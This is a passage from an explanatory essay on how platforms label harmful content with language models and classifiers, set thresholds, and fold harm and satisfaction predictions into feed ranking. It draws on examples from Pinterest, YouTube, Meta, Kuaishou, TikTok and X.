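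Zefr's comparison was less favourable to the models. Its reviewers had an F1 of 0.98, while the best model managed 0.91 at about 3% of the reviewers' cost. The reviewers' score was probably inflated, because their own labels, checked by a senior colleague, served as the correct answers. But some of the models' mistakes were clear, such as when two of them classified a video about a "grass dealer", a lawn care company, as drug-related. Levi and colleagues at Zefr tested models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which are several generations older than those in Pinterest's table.

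Several models can vote on a label, as human raters do. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) tested this on harmful posts about US elections. Majority votes generally agreed with the human consensus better than single models did, especially when the models came from different families. A vote among five models brought no further gain, perhaps because models share some of their mistakes.

Video is the most expensive material to label because a model has to process many images. *Paying for Too Many Tokens?* (2026) reports that sending one frame per second of a TikTok video cost about 50 times as much on average as sending a selection of frames arranged in a single picture. On the TikTok videos, models given this picture and the text did better than models given only the text or only the frames. In judging the sentiment of dialogue, adding frames to the transcript raised the cost without improving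 the results.

Labels from language models can be used to train a smaller classifier that is cheap enough to run on everything, as well as to measure prevalence. Hakimi and colleagues trained German classifiers on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316, and on 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2, which cost about $28. Three of the four classifiers did better with the model's labels. The largest improvement in F1, averaged across hostile and other comments and measured against human judgements, was from 0.726 to 0.771. People confirmed only 61% of the comments that the model had labelled hostile. The larger number of labels seems to have made up for these errors, because classifiers trained on 3,800 labels from either source did about equally well overall.

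The wording of the task affected the model's labels as well as people's. With a single question, GPT-5.2 often treated any negative comment that mentioned immigration as hostile. On welfare and competition for jobs, it flagged 28.7 percentage points more comments than human raters did. With two questions, that difference shrank to 0.7 points, but on border control the model still flagged 49 points more than people did. Every other version the researchers tried had a similar fault.

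### Training the classifier and choosing a threshold

During training, the classifier adjusts its internal parameters until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. It can be a small model built for the purpose or a language model with further training. TikTok uses the second kind for some of its moderation, as Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Filter-And-Refine*. The model sees a video and a question about it, and must answer yes or no. Internally it gives each answer a raw score, and the system converts these into a probability:

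P(yes) = e^(score of yes) / (e^(score of yes) + e^(score of no))

Running such a model on every upload would take too much compute, so a smaller system first compares each new video with known harmful ones and passes on only the 2.5% that look most suspicious. On these videos, the model's best F1 was 61%, compared with 37% for a conventional classifier, and the model needed only 2% as many human labels. In an online experiment on 12 types of violation, the system acted on 41% more content, and precision improved. But the model can't catch a harmful video that the first stage doesn't pass on, and new kinds of harm are the least likely to resemble known examples.

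The company then has to choose a threshold. Take an invented platform with 1,000,000 items, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, are harmful:

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful items flagged | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| Harmless items flagged | 9,950 | 995 |
| All flags | 13,950 | 3,495 |
| Precision | 29% | 72% |

Because there are 199 harmless items for every harmful one, most of the flags at the looser threshold are wrong, even with a false-positive rate of 1%. The stricter threshold removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but misses half of the harmful items. The better threshold depends on what happens to a flagged item, since wrongly deleting a post does more damage than wrongly moving it a few places down a feed.

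False alarms also distort the measurement of prevalence. Dobi and colleagues give the relationship, which holds for a human rater or a language model as well as for a classifier:

Measured prevalence = recall × true prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − true prevalence)

If every item on the invented platform gets the same number of views, the looser threshold gives a measured prevalence of 1.395%, nearly three times the true 0.5%. Staff who know the error rates can reverse the calculation: (1.395% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 0.5%. But the result is sensitive to small errors in those rates. If they estimate the false-positive rate at 1.1% instead of 1%, they get 0.37%, about a quarter too low. For this reason, Pinterest writes its prompts mainly to avoid false alarms, as long as recall stays high enough, and distrusts sudden rises in measured prevalence until specialists have looked at the items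 behind them.

The same threshold can mean different things for different classifiers. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest experiment that filtered one category of content at a score of 0.70 and another at 0.10. A score of 0.10 doesn't necessarily mean a 10% chance that the item belongs to the category, because a classifier's scores may be systematically too high or too low. Pinterest checks for this by dividing the scores into ranges and using labels from a language model to estimate the share of views in each range that go to content in the category.

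### When people review the items

Human reviewers can work without a classifier when there are few items or when each one needs research, as in fact-checking. YouTube has also paid outside evaluators to judge borderline videos. But such judgements often become training data for a model, because no workforce can review everything on a large platform.

More often, review comes after the classifier. For example, the New York Times used a toxicity model from Jigsaw, a Google unit, to sort readers' comments before moderators read them. A company can also use two thresholds, acting automatically on items that score above the stricter one and sending those between the two to reviewers. On the invented platform, that would mean acting automatically on 3,495 items and reviewing 10,455. If the reviewers made no mistakes, they would find another 1,500 harmful items, about one in every seven they read.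 The platform would then catch 80% of the harm and wrongly act on only 995 items.

With a weak classifier, moderators have to read many more posts to catch most of the harmful ones. Tonneau and colleagues calculated that moderators using the best public detectors would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. For English, 10% was 5.1 million tweets a day. If moderators read only 1%, they would catch between 20% and 40% of hateful tweets in most languages and countries.

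Review can also miss mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence, because moderators usually get only the uncertain cases. In the German study, such mistakes were more common when the labels came from a language model. Between 11% and 30% of errors had a confidence above 90% when GPT-5.2 supplied the labels, compared with 2% to 14% when humans did. A company that switches to cheaper labels may therefore send a smaller share of the classifier's mistakes to reviewers, even if the classifier makes fewer overall. Checking a few random items at every score level would reveal the confident mistakes.

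### Does the label measure the concept?

A classifier can reproduce its labels perfectly and still fail to identify what the labels were meant to represent. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the intended concept. High agreement between raters doesn't guarantee construct validity, because the raters may all be applying the same poor definition.

Hate speech detectors can give high scores to posts that aren't hateful. Tonneau and colleagues define hate speech as an attack on people because of characteristics such as race or gender, and treat a general insult as merely offensive. Detectors often confuse the two because the same swear words appear in both. Among the 50 tweets that the best detector for each language or country rated most hateful, an average of 32.3% were only offensive. Others quoted hateful remarks to report or condemn them. A platform that relied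 on these scores would partly be measuring rudeness, and might punish people for speaking out against hate.

People can also dispute the definition itself, and more careful raters can't settle that dispute. Under the German guidelines, a comment is hostile if it blames immigrants for economic problems. Someone who writes that immigration has pushed up rents may see this as an argument about policy, which the researchers did not mean to count as hostile.

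Toxicity classifiers can also learn racial bias from their training labels. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that raters in widely used datasets tended to give toxic labels to tweets with features of African American English. Classifiers learned the pattern and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect. Raters who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. At least part of the bias therefore came from the rating task, where people judged words without knowing how the speakers use them.

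Later work suggests that raters' views also affect the labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. The paper also describes how a classifier can learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of toxicity if the name appears mostly in abusive examples. A harmless post by a member of that group may then get a high toxicity score.

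The bias persists in more recent tests. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used toxicity model gave text in African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of text in standard American English. A single threshold would probably flag more of the African American English text, though average scores don't show how many harmless posts would be affected. Language models may have the same problem. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) examined reward models, which score possible answers while a language model is in training. Their scores matched human preferences 4% less often on average for texts in African American Language. The study didn't test content labelling, but it gives companies reason to check for dialect bias before they replace raters with language models.

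Majority votes can hide such differences between raters. If two of three raters find a post harmless, the dataset usually records it as harmless, even if the third is the only one who belongs to the group in question. The six German raters were mostly white and all lived in Germany. On the most contested topics, pairs of them agreed only 56% to 69% of the time, compared with over 90% on clear-cut ones. Hakimi and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison with labels that reflected how divided the raters were, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. This makes the result more robust, but it is still unknown what a more varied group would have said.

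Classifiers also tend to be worse outside English and other European languages. On the random tweets, the best public detectors had an average precision of 23.1% for five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. But English scored only 10.1%, even though it has by far the most training data. The amount of data had no significant link with performance, which depended more on whether the data covered the groups that people actually attack. For example, much of the hate in English was political, but academic datasets contain little political hate. Some of these figures are uncertain because a sample of 20,000 tweets could contain very few hateful ones. Kenya's sample contained only 31.

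Language models have made it easier to get labels in languages other than English, but the quality of those labels still varies. GPT-5.2 produced useful training labels in German. The older models in Zefr's test were generally worse on videos that weren't in English, and all of those models misclassified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as being about drugs, alcohol or tobacco.

### Relabelling as content and rules change

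Labels go out of date when a company changes its rules. When this happens at Pinterest, specialists relabel the golden set under the new policy. Before the change affects anyone, staff compare the old and new labels to see which items have become forbidden or allowed. They then test reviewers and language models against the new labels. Pinterest also sometimes relabels older samples, so that a new definition doesn't look like a change in what users saw.

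Content can change even when the rules stay the same. Tian and colleagues describe two regular checks on Pinterest's language models. In the first, the model labels the newest items in the golden set, and a drop in quality suggests that it can't handle new kinds of content. In the second, the same model labels the same old items again. The results should match the earlier ones, so a difference points to a technical fault.

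Kuaishou updates its classifier daily by adding new violations to the training data. Its list of violations began with 15 categories and has grown to over 100. When raters can't place a harmful video in any of them, a language model suggests a new category, which people review before adding it to the list. In A/B tests, users reported 20% fewer videos with the system. But Lu and colleagues chose many of the training examples because users had reported or disliked them, so the system may do much less about harms that users rarely complain about.

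## Changing what the ranking optimises

A classifier has no effect on what users see until the recommender takes its output into account. The simplest way to do this is to subtract a penalty from each item's score:

score = Σ wᵢ · P(actionᵢ) − λ · q

The sum is an ordinary value formula with weights wᵢ. The new term contains q, the classifier's estimated probability that the item is harmful, and λ (lambda), the weight of the penalty. X's negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports also lower a post's score, but they apply to predictions of what a particular user will do, whereas q is the same for every user.

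### Choosing the weight of the penalty

Suppose post A scores 0.40 and post B scores 0.22 before the penalty. The classifier gives A a 40% probability of being harmful (q = 0.40) and B a 5% probability (q = 0.05).

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.22 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.205 | A |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.19 | B |

The posts change places when 0.40 − 0.40λ = 0.22 − 0.05λ, which is at λ = 0.18 / 0.35, or about 0.51. Staff can use the predictions to estimate how much engagement they would gain by putting A first, and how much likelier users would be to see something harmful. But setting λ above or below 0.51 requires a value judgement about whether the gain is worth the risk. A/B tests can measure how prevalence and watch time change at each value of λ, but someone still has to pick one. Leaving the term out is also a choice, because it sets λ to 0.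 Companies make similar choices when they weight the predicted actions. In 2018, for example, Facebook changed its weights to favour interactions such as comments.

A penalty is more gradual than a threshold. At λ = 0.6, post B's 5% probability of harm lowers its score by only 0.03. But the penalty is accurate only if the probabilities are. If a classifier's estimates are all twice as high as they should be, the effect is the same as doubling λ. If they are too high for one group of users, that group's posts lose more than they should. With the toxicity model in Ghimire's test, for example, text in African American English would on average lose 1.8 times as much as text in standard American English.

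A penalty also leaves every item in the ranking. At λ = 0.6, a post that scores 0.90 on engagement still scores 0.30 after the penalty, even if the classifier gives it a 100% probability of being harmful, so it ranks above both A and B. The harmful posts that attract the most engagement are therefore the most likely to stay near the top. Raising λ would push them down, but it would also penalise borderline posts more.

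### Penalties, training objectives and limits

Engineers can change λ without retraining anything, because the formula combines predictions that the model has already made. Adding a training objective changes the model itself. Training works by reducing the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. With a new objective, the loss has a new part:

total loss = loss on existing tasks + λ · loss on the new task

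λ sets how much errors on the new task count during training. The new task might be to predict whether raters would call an item clickbait, or whether a user would rate it highly. The model then learns to represent items and users in ways that help it do this task as well as predict clicks.

A limit works differently again. The company decides how much harm it will accept and asks for the most engaging ranking that stays within that amount:

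maximise Σ wᵢ · P(actionᵢ), subject to prevalence ≤ a chosen level

Suppose an app shows each user a single post, either A or B. If the classifier's probabilities are right, showing everyone A would send 40% of views to harmful posts, and showing everyone B would send 5%. With a limit of 20%, the app could show A to at most three in seven users. The system can raise the penalty weight λ until prevalence falls to the limit, so nobody has to choose λ in advance.

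The difference matters when the supply of content changes. If harmful posts multiply during an election campaign, prevalence will usually rise under a fixed penalty. Under a limit, the penalty has to rise instead, and the company may lose more engagement than it expected. A limit also moves the value judgement from λ to the permitted level, which may be easier to discuss because more people can form an opinion on whether one view in a thousand is too many than on whether λ should be 0.3 or 0.6.

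### YouTube's multi-task ranker

YouTube provides a well-documented early example of adding training objectives. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) described the system that suggested a new video to someone who was already watching one. The system scored a few hundred candidates with one model trained to predict several measures of engagement, such as clicks and time spent watching, and of satisfaction, such as likes, ratings, and whether people dismissed a recommendation.

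For yes-or-no actions, the loss was high when the model had given a low probability to what the user did. For quantities such as ratings, the loss was the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. The system then multiplied the predictions together, with a weight for each. Engineers tuned these weights by hand to get the best results on both engagement and satisfaction, so even with the new objectives they still had to choose between the two.

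A model trained on several tasks at once can get worse at some of them. For example, a shocking title may increase clicks but lower ratings, so what helps the model predict one can make it worse at predicting the other. Zhao and colleagues gave the model a set of small sub-networks, called experts, that all the tasks shared. Each task had its own gate, which set how much the task used each expert, so related tasks could use the same experts and conflicting tasks could use different ones.

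The team compared this design with a simpler model in live tests on YouTube. With four experts and no extra computation, time spent on recommended videos rose by 0.20% and satisfaction ratings in user surveys improved by 1.22%. With eight experts and about 65% more computation, the gains were 0.45% and 3.07%. Enlarging the simpler model by the same amount also produced gains of 0.1% and 1.89%, so size alone could explain about three-fifths of the 3.07% gain in satisfaction. Both designs learned to predict satisfaction as well as engagement, so the tests measured the benefit of the experts but not how much YouTube gained by adding satisfaction objectives.

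The old ranking also affects what a new model learns. People tend to click on videos near the top of a list whether or not those videos suit them best, so a model trained on clicks may learn to favour whatever is already ranked highly. Zhao and colleagues added a small side network that learned how much of a click was due to the video's position and the user's device. When the system ranked new videos, it left the position blank. Engagement rose by 0.24%, compared with a fall of 0.07% when they gave the position to the main model as another input.

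YouTube was still using a multi-task ranker in 2023, when *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (Gilmer, Wei and colleagues) reported that the loss of larger models could suddenly grow during training, which could make them unusable. Engineers who add an objective are therefore adding it to a system that is already hard to train.

### Weights that adjust themselves

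A year later, in *Learned Ranking Function*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024) described a newer YouTube system that replaces the hand-made formula. They note that Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou used formulas to combine predictions and chose the weights by automated search. This search gets harder as the number of weights grows. YouTube's system instead learns how to turn predictions of short-term behaviour into a ranking that serves long-term satisfaction.

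It assumes that a user looks down the list and, at each video, clicks, leaves or moves on to the next. The best order then comes from ranking the videos by this score:

score = P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave)) × lift

The lift is the difference in future value between a user who clicks the video and one who leaves the list. Leaving has some value because people may come back to YouTube through search or the home page. Suppose one video has a 10% chance of a click, a 2% chance of driving the user away and a lift of 3. Another has a 20% chance of a click, a 20% chance of driving the user away and a lift of 4. The first scores 2.5 and the second 2.0. The first video is less likely to be clicked, but it ranks higher because it is much less likely to drive the user away.

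The system maximises one main objective while keeping the others above set minimums. When the weights were fixed, engineers often had to search for new ones after adding a feature or changing the model. YouTube now updates the weights automatically. It occasionally moves a random candidate to the top of the list and measures how well the combined scores correlate with each secondary objective on these videos. If the correlation for an objective is too low, the system adjusts that objective's weight until it meets the minimum, while disturbing the main objective as little as possible.

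A company could use the same method to control a harm by making its avoidance a secondary objective. But requiring a minimum correlation is weaker than capping prevalence. If the candidate pool gets worse, the scores can still meet the required correlation with harmlessness while users see more harmful videos.

### Facebook Reels' survey model

Optimising for satisfaction requires labels, and likes and dismissals are only indirect ones. In January 2026, Meta described how it uses survey answers to rank Reels, Facebook's short videos. It calls its survey model the User True Interest Survey model. Every day, in randomly chosen viewing sessions, Facebook asks people one question about a video they have just seen: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5.

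People who answer surveys may differ from those who ignore them, so Meta weights the answers to correct for this and for how it sampled the sessions. Suppose a company surveys 1,000 frequent users and 1,000 occasional ones. Among the frequent users, 10% respond, and 80% of those say the video matches their interests. Among the occasional users, 2% respond, and 40% of those say it matches. Without weighting, 88 of the 120 answers are matches, or 73%. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate counts each frequent user's answer 10 times and each occasional user's 50 times, which lowers the result to 60%. This is correct if the people who didn't respond would have answered like the respondents in their group, but no weighting can fix the result if they would have answered differently.

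TikTok has tested a correction of this kind. In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained a second model to predict who would respond to a survey, then gave more weight to answers from people who seemed unlikely to respond. They judged the survey model by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is no better than chance). When the survey asked whether people liked a video, the correction raised the AUC from 0.742 to 0.766. In the quarter of cases where a response was least likely, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.855, although that quarter must have contained few answers to test the model on.

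Meta next reduces the five answers to two. This makes the model simpler to train and removes some of the noise, since people use the scale differently and one person's 4 may be another's 5. It also discards information, because a video that missed someone's interests entirely may get the same label as one that matched them moderately.

The survey model is a small layer on top of the main ranker, which already predicts likes, shares, watch time and other behaviour from huge amounts of data. The layer takes those predictions and some features of the user and the video as inputs, and estimates the probability of a favourable answer. It might learn, for example, that a likely share is a better sign of interest than a likely long watch. Facebook collects only thousands of answers a day across its video products. That is very little data for training a large model from scratch, but a small layer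 has much less to learn.

Meta uses the estimate at two stages. In the final ranking, the estimate is one input to the value formula, so videos that seem to match the user's interests get a modest boost and others move down. But the formula can only reorder videos that are already candidates, and a video about an obscure hobby may never become one if the search for candidates relies on popularity. Meta therefore also uses the survey model to revise the interest profiles that help it find candidates, and trains some retrieval models to reproduce the survey model's predictions.

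Meta compared the survey model with the rule it had used before to guess people's interests:

| | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. Together, the three figures indicate that about 39% of the videos in the comparison matched people's interests, so choosing videos at random would have given about that precision, not far below the old rule's 48.3%. Always predicting "no match" would have been correct about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule, but it would never have found anything to recommend. The survey model is clearly better than any of these, but more than a third of the matches it identifies are wrong, and it misses about a third of the true matches.

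In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and integrity violations (content that breaks Meta's rules) fell by 0.34%. Meta also found that people saw more high-quality niche videos and fewer generic popular ones.

The improvement in ratings is good evidence that the model can predict people's survey answers and that the feed can use those predictions. It is weaker evidence that people were better off, because Meta trained the model on much the same question it used to judge the result. The rise in engagement makes it unlikely that people merely changed how they filled in the survey. Meta lists several unsolved problems, including serving people with little history on the platform, bias in the surveys, and a lack of variety in the recommendations.

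### Training the ranker on questionnaires

Facebook's survey model adds a prediction to the formula and leaves the main ranker largely unchanged. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, January 2026) describes how Kuaishou uses people's answers to train the ranker itself. Kuaishou shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" below some videos. People can answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain with a single tap while the video keeps playing.

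The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and viewers answer it fewer than 2% of those times. A million views therefore yield a million records of watch time but fewer than 100 answers. If engineers simply mixed the two kinds of data, the answers would have almost no influence on training.

Li and colleagues deal with this by giving the answers their own part of the model. They attach a small set of extra parameters to the main ranker and split the upper layers into two branches, one for behaviour and one for satisfaction. The behaviour branch can use what the extra parameters have learned, but behavioural data can't overwrite them. The satisfaction branch can likewise use the main ranker's knowledge without changing it. The complete training loss has three parts:

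total loss = behaviour loss + λ₁ · satisfaction loss + λ₂ · alignment loss

The behaviour and satisfaction losses both compare pairs of videos in which one did better than the other, judged by people's behaviour for the first loss and by their answers for the second. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(d), where d is the better video's score minus the other's and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the better video's score is 2 higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it is 2 lower, the loss is about 2.13, so training raises the better video's score and lowers the other's.

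The alignment loss transfers some of the answers' influence to the behaviour branch, the only branch Kuaishou uses when it ranks videos for users. It adapts direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. For each pair of videos with different answers, the loss trains the behaviour branch to favour the satisfying video more strongly than the satisfaction branch does. Training is continuous, so the ranker can adjust to new answers as they arrive.

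Kuaishou ran a seven-day A/B test on 5.1% of its main traffic, in two settings. Satisfied answers rose by 0.93% in one and 0.53% in the other, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both, and people forwarded about 2% more videos. These gains are smaller than Facebook's, but the companies asked different questions and started from different rankers, so we can't tell from these tests which method is better. A week is also too short to tell whether people remain more satisfied.

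The weights again needed careful tuning. In tests on past data, raising λ₂ improved the predictions at first but made them worse beyond some point. Li and colleagues suggest that too much emphasis on the questionnaire answers weakens what the model learns from behaviour. The tests measured how well the model ranked videos by those same answers, so with so few of them, the ranker apparently needs behavioural data even to predict satisfaction. The best λ₁ also differed between the two settings, so a company can't tune it once and use the same value everywhere.

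Kuaishou's data, however, leave out videos that people quickly abandon. The question appears only after someone has watched at least seven seconds or half of the video, a delay Li and colleagues chose so that people would have seen enough to judge. People who swipe away in disgust before then never get a chance to say that they were dissatisfied.

### What survey models add to classifiers

A survey model's prediction, unlike q, differs from user to user, so it can help the ranking show a long video about locomotives to a railway enthusiast and not to most other people. At TikTok, the three features that contributed most to the survey model's predictions were language, region and device, all of which describe the viewer's situation.

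Survey models also need no detailed definition of what they detect. Meta found that a good match depends on a video's audio, production style, mood and purpose as well as its topic. Guidelines telling raters how to weigh these for each user would be hard to write, but people can answer a question about their own interests without any guidelines. Companies can also use survey models to decide what to show more of, whereas they use harm classifiers mostly to decide what to show less of.

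In exchange, the company gets less explanation. A low prediction doesn't reveal whether the video was dull, offensive or merely in the wrong language, and staff can't check it against a written policy as they can with a classifier's decision. The result also depends on the question. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, compared three that Meta put to users in 18 countries:

- To what extent does this video match your interests? (58,872 responses)
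- Was this video worth your time? (76,263 responses)
- How likely are you to return to the platform to view more posts like this? (63,708 responses)

The researchers averaged each person's answers within a type of content and then compared the questions. Intention to return had a correlation of 0.58 with interest and 0.63 with time well spent, so the answers were related but far from interchangeable. Intention to return was closer to time well spent for motivational, educational and do-it-yourself videos, and closer to interest for videos about celebrities, technology and fashion. Rankers trained on answers to different questions would probably favour somewhat different videos.

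Bakhshi and colleagues recommend the question about returning because, of the three, it best predicted whether people came back the next day. A model based on it also improved engagement, retention and content quality in a 14-day A/B test. But people can expect to return to something they wish they could stop watching, so a question that predicts what the company wants to increase doesn't necessarily measure what is good for users.

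### What interest doesn't reveal about harm

On Facebook Reels, low ratings fell by 6.84% with the survey model relative to the comparison group, but the integrity violations people saw fell by only 0.34%. This suggests that asking people whether a video interests them reveals little about whether it breaks the rules. Some of the remaining violations may well match the interests of the people who see them.

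A survey term can work against a harm term. Suppose post A is an extreme dieting video and the user is a teenager preoccupied with weight loss. The survey model predicts a 90% chance that she will say A matches her interests and a 50% chance for B. If the company adds this probability to the formula with a weight of 0.2, A gains 0.18 and B gains 0.10. At λ = 0.6, B led by 0.19 to 0.16 without the survey term, but with it A leads by 0.34 to 0.29. The company would have to raise λ above about 0.74 to put B first again. The survey model is working correctly here, because the video does match her interests.

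Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform that can infer that a user has an eating disorder should withhold dieting videos she wants to see, if research indicates that they do harm. Respecting her choice and protecting her health then require different rankings, and better survey data can't resolve the conflict. Inferring her condition also raises a privacy question, even if the purpose is to help her.

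The timing of a survey also limits what it can measure. Facebook and Kuaishou ask about a video during or just after viewing, when people know whether they enjoyed it but not whether fifty similar videos will leave them anxious. Someone who believes a false health claim may find the video interesting and satisfying. The people whom a hateful video attacks may not be among the viewers surveyed.

Companies can ask users about harm directly. TikTok's second survey asks whether a video is suitable for the platform. People who answer no, or say it is suitable only for adults, can then give a reason, such as sexual, hateful, violent or disgusting content. Yu and colleagues train the survey model to predict each answer separately and add the predictions to the ranking score, each with its own weight. After TikTok launched the model, "inappropriate" answers fell by 2.06%, reports by 1.75% and dislikes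 by 2.57%. People can report or dislike any video without being surveyed, so the falls in reports and dislikes make it less likely that the model improved only the survey answers.

Even this question measures only what viewers consider inappropriate. If a recommender is good at finding a sympathetic audience for a hateful video, most of that audience may say the video is suitable. For such videos, the ranking still needs a q from raters outside the audience.

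## Filtering and demoting items when the feed is served

A company can also act on a classifier's output without changing the value formula or the ranking model. Staff write a rule, such as "don't recommend anything with a q above 0.5", and the system applies it each time it builds a feed.

### What a rule can do to a post

Removing a post is the most drastic option. Suppose a harmless post would get 1,000 views, 400 from its author's followers and 600 from other people. If the classifier wrongly flags the post and the platform removes it, the author loses all 1,000 views, but normally finds out. According to X's *Our range of enforcement options*, X hides the post behind a notice, and the author has to delete it or appeal before posting again.

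A platform can instead leave the post up but exclude it from recommendations. The author then keeps the 400 views from followers and loses the other 600. A false alarm does less harm this way but is harder to notice, because views go up and down for many reasons. X's *About specific instances when a post’s reach may be limited* lists quality ranking, experiments and technical problems among them.

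A demotion usually multiplies the post's score by a number below 1. The effect on views depends on how many other posts have scores between the old value and the new one. If few do, a post whose score is halved may drop only a place or two, but if hundreds do, almost nobody sees it. Authors can therefore hardly tell whether their posts were demoted or just drew less interest than usual. In 2021, Facebook published a list of the kinds of content it demotes, but not how much reach they lose. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) reported that officials feared such details would help people game the system.

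Limits on repetition lower a post's score when the feed already contains something similar, such as another post by the same author. They don't need a harm classifier, so they can't misclassify a post as harmful. But a simple limit treats ten earthquake updates from a newspaper the same as ten advertisements from one person. The limit applies separately in each viewer's feed, so there may be no label on the post for the author to see or appeal.

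The platform can also hide or demote a post until a person has reviewed it. Facebook has demoted posts awaiting review after its systems flagged them as possible rule violations. A false alarm then delays the post's normal distribution, which matters most for news. X drops many posts from consideration once they are 48 hours old, so a post that reviewers clear after two days can gain little more reach.

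Users often call a hidden restriction a "shadowban". Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing The Secret Power*, note that reducing a post's visibility may limit harm but can also suppress dissent, so it matters whether a post's author can find out and object. When Twitter began labelling some restricted posts in 2023, authors could send feedback but had no guarantee of a reply, according to Twitter's *Freedom of Speech, Not Reach*. X now says that authors can appeal these labels. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for restricting a post's visibility, including by demotion. The blogger onyxdigital, in *Demoted, but not labelled*, points out that users in South Africa have no comparable right.

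### Small changes near a threshold

Posts A and B have engagement scores of 0.40 and 0.22, and A has a 40% probability of being harmful. A filter that removes posts with a probability of harm above 50% leaves A first. A rule that halves the engagement score of posts with a probability of harm above 30% lowers A's score to 0.20, just below B's.

Such a rule treats all posts on the same side of the threshold the same way, regardless of their distance from it. The table shows how A's score would change with the classifier's estimate and includes the subtracted penalty for comparison.

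| | Penalty at λ = 0.6 | Halving above 0.3 | Filter at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if q = 0.29 | 0.226 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A, if q = 0.31 | 0.214 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| A, if q = 0.49 | 0.106 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| A, if q = 0.51 | 0.094 | 0.20 | removed |
| B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

When q rises from 0.29 to 0.31, the penalty lowers A's score by only 0.012, but the halving rule lowers it by 0.20 and puts B first. When q rises from 0.31 to 0.49, the halving rule leaves the score unchanged, although A has become much more likely to be harmful. Few classifiers are accurate to two percentage points, so what happens to posts near a threshold is partly luck. A new version of the classifier can move many posts across the threshold at once, even if it is no stricter on average. Authors can also reword a post until it scores just below the threshold.

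Engineers can smooth out the jump by lowering the multiplier gradually, for example from 1 at q = 0.2 to 0.5 at q = 0.4. Raising q from 0.29 to 0.31 would then lower A's score from 0.31 to 0.29. A fixed step is easier to explain to an author, though, because a post either has the label or doesn't.

Multipliers also need care when scores can be negative, as in a formula with negative weights. Halving a score of −0.2 gives −0.1, which moves the post up.

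### X's For You feed, step by step

X's code shows how a large platform combines these actions. X published it on 20 January 2026, and Elon Musk promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The versions differ a good deal. codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, reports that the January code predicted the probability of 18 responses to a post, as well as the viewing time. X's documentation from May lists 15 responses. The much larger release of 13 August makes about 60 predictions per post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code.

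**Filters before scoring.** In the January version, ten filters reduced the pool before the ranker scored anything. They removed duplicates, old posts, incomplete records, the viewer's own posts, posts the viewer had already seen, and subscriber-only posts the viewer couldn't open. They also removed posts from blocked or muted accounts and posts containing words the viewer had muted. The filters did routine cleanup or carried out the viewer's own instructions, and none used a harm classifier.

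The value formula then takes a weighted sum of the ranker's predictions. In August, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 5. Antipov reported much larger negative weights for unwanted responses: −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for "Not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

The weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to counts of past actions. Some readers instead divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added an explanation to the code the next day. A report is on average more than 1,000 times less likely than a like. Suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it. The predicted like adds 0.025 to the score and the predicted report subtracts about 0.012. If another viewer has the same chance of liking the post but a 0.02% chance of reporting it, the predicted report subtracts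 about 0.047, which more than cancels the predicted like.

Mass reports meant to bury a post therefore don't subtract a fixed amount from its score. X also says that a negative response affects ranking only if the person saw the post in the home feed, so reports from people who followed a link in a group chat shouldn't have the same effect. Mass reporting could still hurt a post in other ways, such as by drawing moderators' attention.

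**Adjustments to the score.** If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, the system moves the score into a narrow band just above zero. Such posts still rank below all the others, and later multipliers can't raise them by accident. The system then limits repetition with a multiplier that depends on how many posts by the same author are ahead in the ranking:

multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ

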